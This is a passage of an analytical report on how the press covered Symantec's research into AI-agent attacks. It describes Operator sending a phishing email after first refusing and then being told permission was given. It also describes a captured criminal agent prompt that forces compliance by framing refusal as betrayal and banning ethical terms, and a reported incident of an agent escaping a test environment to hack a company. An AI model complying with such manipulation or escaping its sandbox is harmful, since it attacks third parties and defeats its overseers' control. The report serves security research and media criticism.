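Most of the 127,000 requests to the honeypot were much simpler. According to Markovic, they were searches for AI services, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for exposed configuration files, so they do not show how many attackers have an agent like this one.

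Other researchers had already seen attackers run offensive tools through hijacked models. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent Hijacking Exposed AI Backends to Power Offensive Operations* describes a request on 19 March 2026 that gave an exposed Ollama server access to 150 tools from HexStrike AI, an open-source framework. That is twice as many as in Symantec's capture, and anyone can download them, so a long list is weak evidence of an attacker's skill. In June, Sysdig observed an attacker using exposed models as the "brain" of an automated hacking tool.

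Symantec's researchers argued that combining familiar techniques in one self-directed agent lowers the skill needed for a broad campaign. Poireault quotes them as saying that an operator "can hand the model a goal and let it work". This is plausible, especially if skilled developers pass finished agents on to others. The novices in Talos's logs struggled partly because they tried to build their own tools. But the honeypot captured an agent's instructions, which could not show how skilled the operator was or whether a beginner could have made the agent work.

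## How the press reported the findings

The press covered both the Operator test of March 2025 and the honeypot report of October 2026. Reporters mostly got the basic facts right, but several headlines and summaries overstated the evidence. The press introduced some of this exaggeration, though some of the emphasis was already in Symantec's posts.

### The Operator test

Symantec reported that Operator refused the first request, that the target was a member of the team, and that the researchers thought the technology was "still in its infancy". Hackread's *Symantec Demonstrates OpenAI’s Operator Agent in PoC Phishing Attack*, SC Media and TechRadar differed in how many of these details they kept, though the details help a reader judge the test.

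| Outlet | First refusal | Target | "Infancy" caveat | Outside comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC Media | Left out | Left out | Left out | SlashNext and Oasis Security |
| TechRadar | Quoted | "The victim" | Left out | OpenAI |
| Hackread | Reported | An employee of the organisation | Paraphrased | SlashNext |

SC Media hardly described the test. It quoted Symantec's warning that attackers could use agents "to create infrastructure and mount attacks", then said the researchers had "proved their case". In the test, Operator sent a phishing email but built no infrastructure.

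TechRadar gave more detail, including the refusal, but its choice of quotations made the threat seem closer. Symantec's post follows the "infancy" sentence with a prediction that agents may soon become much more powerful. TechRadar left out the "infancy" sentence and quoted most of the prediction, including the "breach Acme Corp" scenario. It partly balanced this by ending with a reply from OpenAI, which called Operator "still a research preview".

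Hackread's report was the most complete of the three. Its headline called the exercise a "PoC", or proof of concept, and the article explained that the AI had first refused, then complied after being told that permission had been given. The article also referred to "complex attack sequences", though Symantec had called the tasks relatively straightforward.

Grant also covered the test, reporting the refusal and making clear that the target worked for Symantec. Security Boulevard wrote that the attack took "little human intervention", which is close to Symantec's phrase. The next morning, Narayanan (2025), in *AI & Cybersecurity*, shared Dark Reading's story with an Auburn University mailing list, along with a link to the original post. In the summary, Narayanan wrote that Operator had asked for no proof of authorisation, but did not mention that it had first refused.

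The story changed further as outlets rewrote it. Symantec had described older LLMs as "largely passive" and suggested that attackers could "potentially" use agents. SC Media UK's *Symantec: OpenAI's AI Agent Exploitable in Phishing*, which drew on the American SC Media story, attributed the older models' limits to agents. It also reported that agents "have been enhanced to support" phishing infrastructure and intrusions, wording that seems to imply someone had improved them for criminal use.

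Inside Telecom's *Autonomous AI Agents Outsmarting Cybersecurity Defenses* presented one staged test as a trend, saying that agents "are executing end-to-end AI phishing attacks". The term "end-to-end" came from Symantec, but its researchers had used it to describe what they set out to test.

Candid.Technology's *OpenAI Operator can perform phishing attacks autonomously* named O'Brien as the target but reported that Operator wrote the PowerShell script to install a text-editor add-on. The script was meant to gather information about O'Brien's computer, so the error made the attack sound less harmful than it was. The writer seems to have merged two neighbouring sentences in Symantec's post.

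### Why "hijacked" was the wrong word

TechRadar reported in its headline that AI agents "can be hijacked", and described them as "easily hacked" in the line below. Hijacking an agent means taking control of one that somebody else is using, as in prompt injection. In Symantec's test, the researchers were using Operator themselves as ordinary users, so nobody hijacked it.

The distinction affects how a company should defend itself. A company worried about hijacking can limit what its own agents may do and watch them closely. Neither measure would stop the attack that Symantec staged, because the attacker supplies the agent. That attack can target anyone with an email address, including people who don't use AI.

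Guy Feinberg, a product manager at Oasis Security and one of the outside experts quoted in SC Media, recommended giving AI agents only the permissions they need and monitoring them as a company would monitor human users. The advice is sensible for a company that runs agents, but an attacker with an Operator account would not be following the victim's access rules. Oasis sells tools for managing the accounts and permissions of software, which may explain Feinberg's focus.

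### Outside comment as confirmation

SC Media's other expert was Stephen Kowski, field chief technology officer at SlashNext, an email-security company. He said the research showed how simple prompts could get past an AI system's guardrails, and advised companies to adopt "enhanced email filtering that detects AI-generated content". SlashNext sells email filtering, so it has an interest in that advice.

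Hackread used the same recommendation, almost word for word. Both outlets were quoting the same person, though someone who read both articles might think that two experts had backed Symantec's findings.

Even without the commercial interest, Kowski's comment would add very little to the evidence that Operator would do this reliably, because Kowski was responding to Symantec's account and described no separate test. A reporter with access to Operator could have learned more by making the same requests ten times and counting the refusals.

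People who work for security companies can still be useful critics. Expel also sells security services, but its analyst Aaron Walton objected to a particular claim in coverage of the JadePuffer attack, and readers could compare his objection with the evidence.

### The honeypot report

The honeypot findings were harder to report because Symantec had captured a detailed plan for attacks, but none of the attackers' tools had run on its decoy.

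Poireault, writing for Infosecurity Magazine, reported this in the fourth paragraph and repeatedly described what the agent "was designed" to do. Markovic, writing for Help Net Security, mentioned it only near the end, after opening with a description of a tool that "goes looking for" AI models and uses them to plan break-ins. A reader who stopped halfway through that article could easily have thought that Symantec had observed the break-ins.

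Both headlines gave that impression. Poireault's described an agent "Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks", and Markovic's began "Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks". Markovic's is defensible as a general statement, since Sysdig and others have seen attackers use exposed models this way, but Symantec itself captured only an attempt on a decoy.

Symantec's researchers had used similar language. Markovic quotes them as writing that the stolen model "plans and drives the attack", which describes how the operators meant the agent to work. The only model in the researchers' evidence was a decoy that did no planning. The description also would not fit every such tool. In the attack that Sysdig observed, the attacker's software controlled much of the process by leading the model through fixed stages and requiring each answer in a strict format.

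The count of 127,000 requests was also easy to misread. Poireault gave the figure and then wrote that "analyzing this activity" had led the researchers to the agent's methods, which could suggest that the agent had sent most of them. Markovic explained that most of the requests were routine.

Such totals mean little on their own, as another company's decoys show. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that Vectoral, which makes fraud-detection software, ran 14 decoy AI servers for four weeks and received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests were inventory checks, such as asking which models a server offered. Only about 6% of the addresses, roughly 680, asked a model to generate anything. Some of those requests would have been harmless, so the number of attackers with a working agent could be far smaller.

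### How "Skynet" reached the headlines

In the *Terminator* films, Skynet is an AI system that starts a nuclear war. The criminals behind the captured agent used the name first. According to Markovic, they called the instruction to keep attacking without asking permission "Skynet" mode.

Symantec put "skynet" in the web address of its post. Poireault linked to the post but did not use the word in the article. Five days later, TechRadar used it in the headline of its report on the agent, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

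Some outlets misreported where the nickname came from. Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese site, carried an article that credited the researchers with it. Le Fil IA's *Un agent IA en « mode Skynet » détourne des modèles de langage* (2026) credited the trade press, which had supposedly chosen it because the agent could take 100,000 steps by itself. Le Fil IA is a French site where AI agents write the articles and a second model checks the sources. It discloses that no person reads the articles before publication.

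The name "Skynet" came from the operators' prompt, so it isn't the researchers' judgement of how dangerous the agent was. Attackers seem to like dramatic names. Lenhard describes another prompt that told a decoy it was an offensive security engine called "GHOST-UNIT".

"Rogue", in TechRadar's headline, is more misleading than "Skynet". A rogue agent acts against the wishes of the people running it, but the operators had worked hard to make this one obey them. Markovic reports that part of the prompt cast the model as a fictional companion devoted to the operator and treated any refusal as betrayal. It also banned words such as "illegal" and "ethical" from replies containing code.

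Readers in October 2026 had a particular reason to misunderstand the two words together. In August, *‘Skynet Day’* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) had described how an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* cited investigators who found that around 700 agents were involved. "Rogue" was a fair description of those agents because they had escaped their developer's restrictions, whereas Symantec had found a tool that criminals built for crime.

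TechRadar's summary also had the agent "recruiting other agents", though its operators wanted it to find exposed models, which are not agents by themselves.

The strongest exaggeration was in a Russian article, *Нейросети начали сбиваться в банды и взламывать все подряд* (Antipov, 2026). Its headline said that neural networks had begun forming gangs and hacking everything in sight without human help, although its own summary attributed the scheme to criminals. In Norway, *«Skynet»-agent kaprer KI-modeller og kan utføre 100.000 steg helt uten mennesker* (Knudsen, 2026) described a "new, frightening" method of attack. "Frightening" was the outlet's word, but "new" had some basis in Symantec's report, where the researchers said that the techniques were familiar but that the activity "marks a shift in how attackers are using AI".

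### The retailer post

A news search in early December 2026 found no coverage of Symantec's November post on the retailer intrusion. This is a little surprising because the post has much better evidence of a real attack than the honeypot report does.

In December, The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reported on a similar case, an intrusion at an internet service provider that Microsoft had linked to a tool called CyberStrikeAI. The attackers reached subscriber records and planted web shells on three servers within 13 minutes. By comparison, the retailer's attackers in Symantec's post took about 10 minutes to reach a second server.

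With no press coverage of the retailer case, all the emphasis is Symantec's own. The post's title credits AI with reviving the attack, and Symantec writes in the key findings that the pace of such attacks is picking up "sharply". Its certainty also varies within the post. Symantec refers to "what appears to be AI-generated commands" in the line under the title, but in the introduction calls it "clear" that the attackers had begun using AI. It gives its confidence levels later, so a reporter who used only the first few paragraphs could have written an alarming story without misquoting anything.

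The search also found no reporter or researcher who had repeated the team's AI experiments or disputed its findings. Critics may have written where a news search would miss them. A lack of published objections is poor evidence that the findings are right, because few outsiders have the material needed to dispute them.

### The argument over vendor hype

The broader complaint is that security companies exaggerate AI attacks. In November 2025, Forrester described the internet as "rife with prognostications and security vendor hype" on the subject. The companies that warn of these attacks often sell protection against them, and they hold most of the evidence.

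But outsiders usually can't collect that evidence. In the same article, Forrester welcomed Anthropic's report on the Chinese campaign because AI vendors were "the only parties with sufficient visibility" into how attackers use their models. Security companies can make a similar argument about the records from their customers' computers.

The word "only" was too strong. The logs that Biasini analysed came from attackers' machines and covered tools from several companies, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. An AI company mainly sees the use of its own services. When an attacker uses an exposed model on someone else's server, as in Sysdig's case, the company that made the model may see nothing. Symantec's honeypot is useful because a decoy can record that activity.

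AI companies have their own interests in how misuse is reported. Google's November 2026 report covered misuse of Gemini as well as other companies' tools. Admitting that criminals use its product is embarrassing for a company, which makes the admission somewhat more believable, but customers can also take it as evidence that the product is capable.

A company with access to the records can still misinterpret them. An outsider could accept every command in the retailer's logs as genuine and still doubt that a person was copying them from an AI tool. The best check would be for Symantec to show the full records, in confidence if necessary, to researchers who have no product to sell.

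Reporters can't do that checking themselves, but they can ask how many times researchers ran a test and whether an attack succeeded. SC Media, TechRadar and Hackread covered the Operator test without reporting how many attempts it took.
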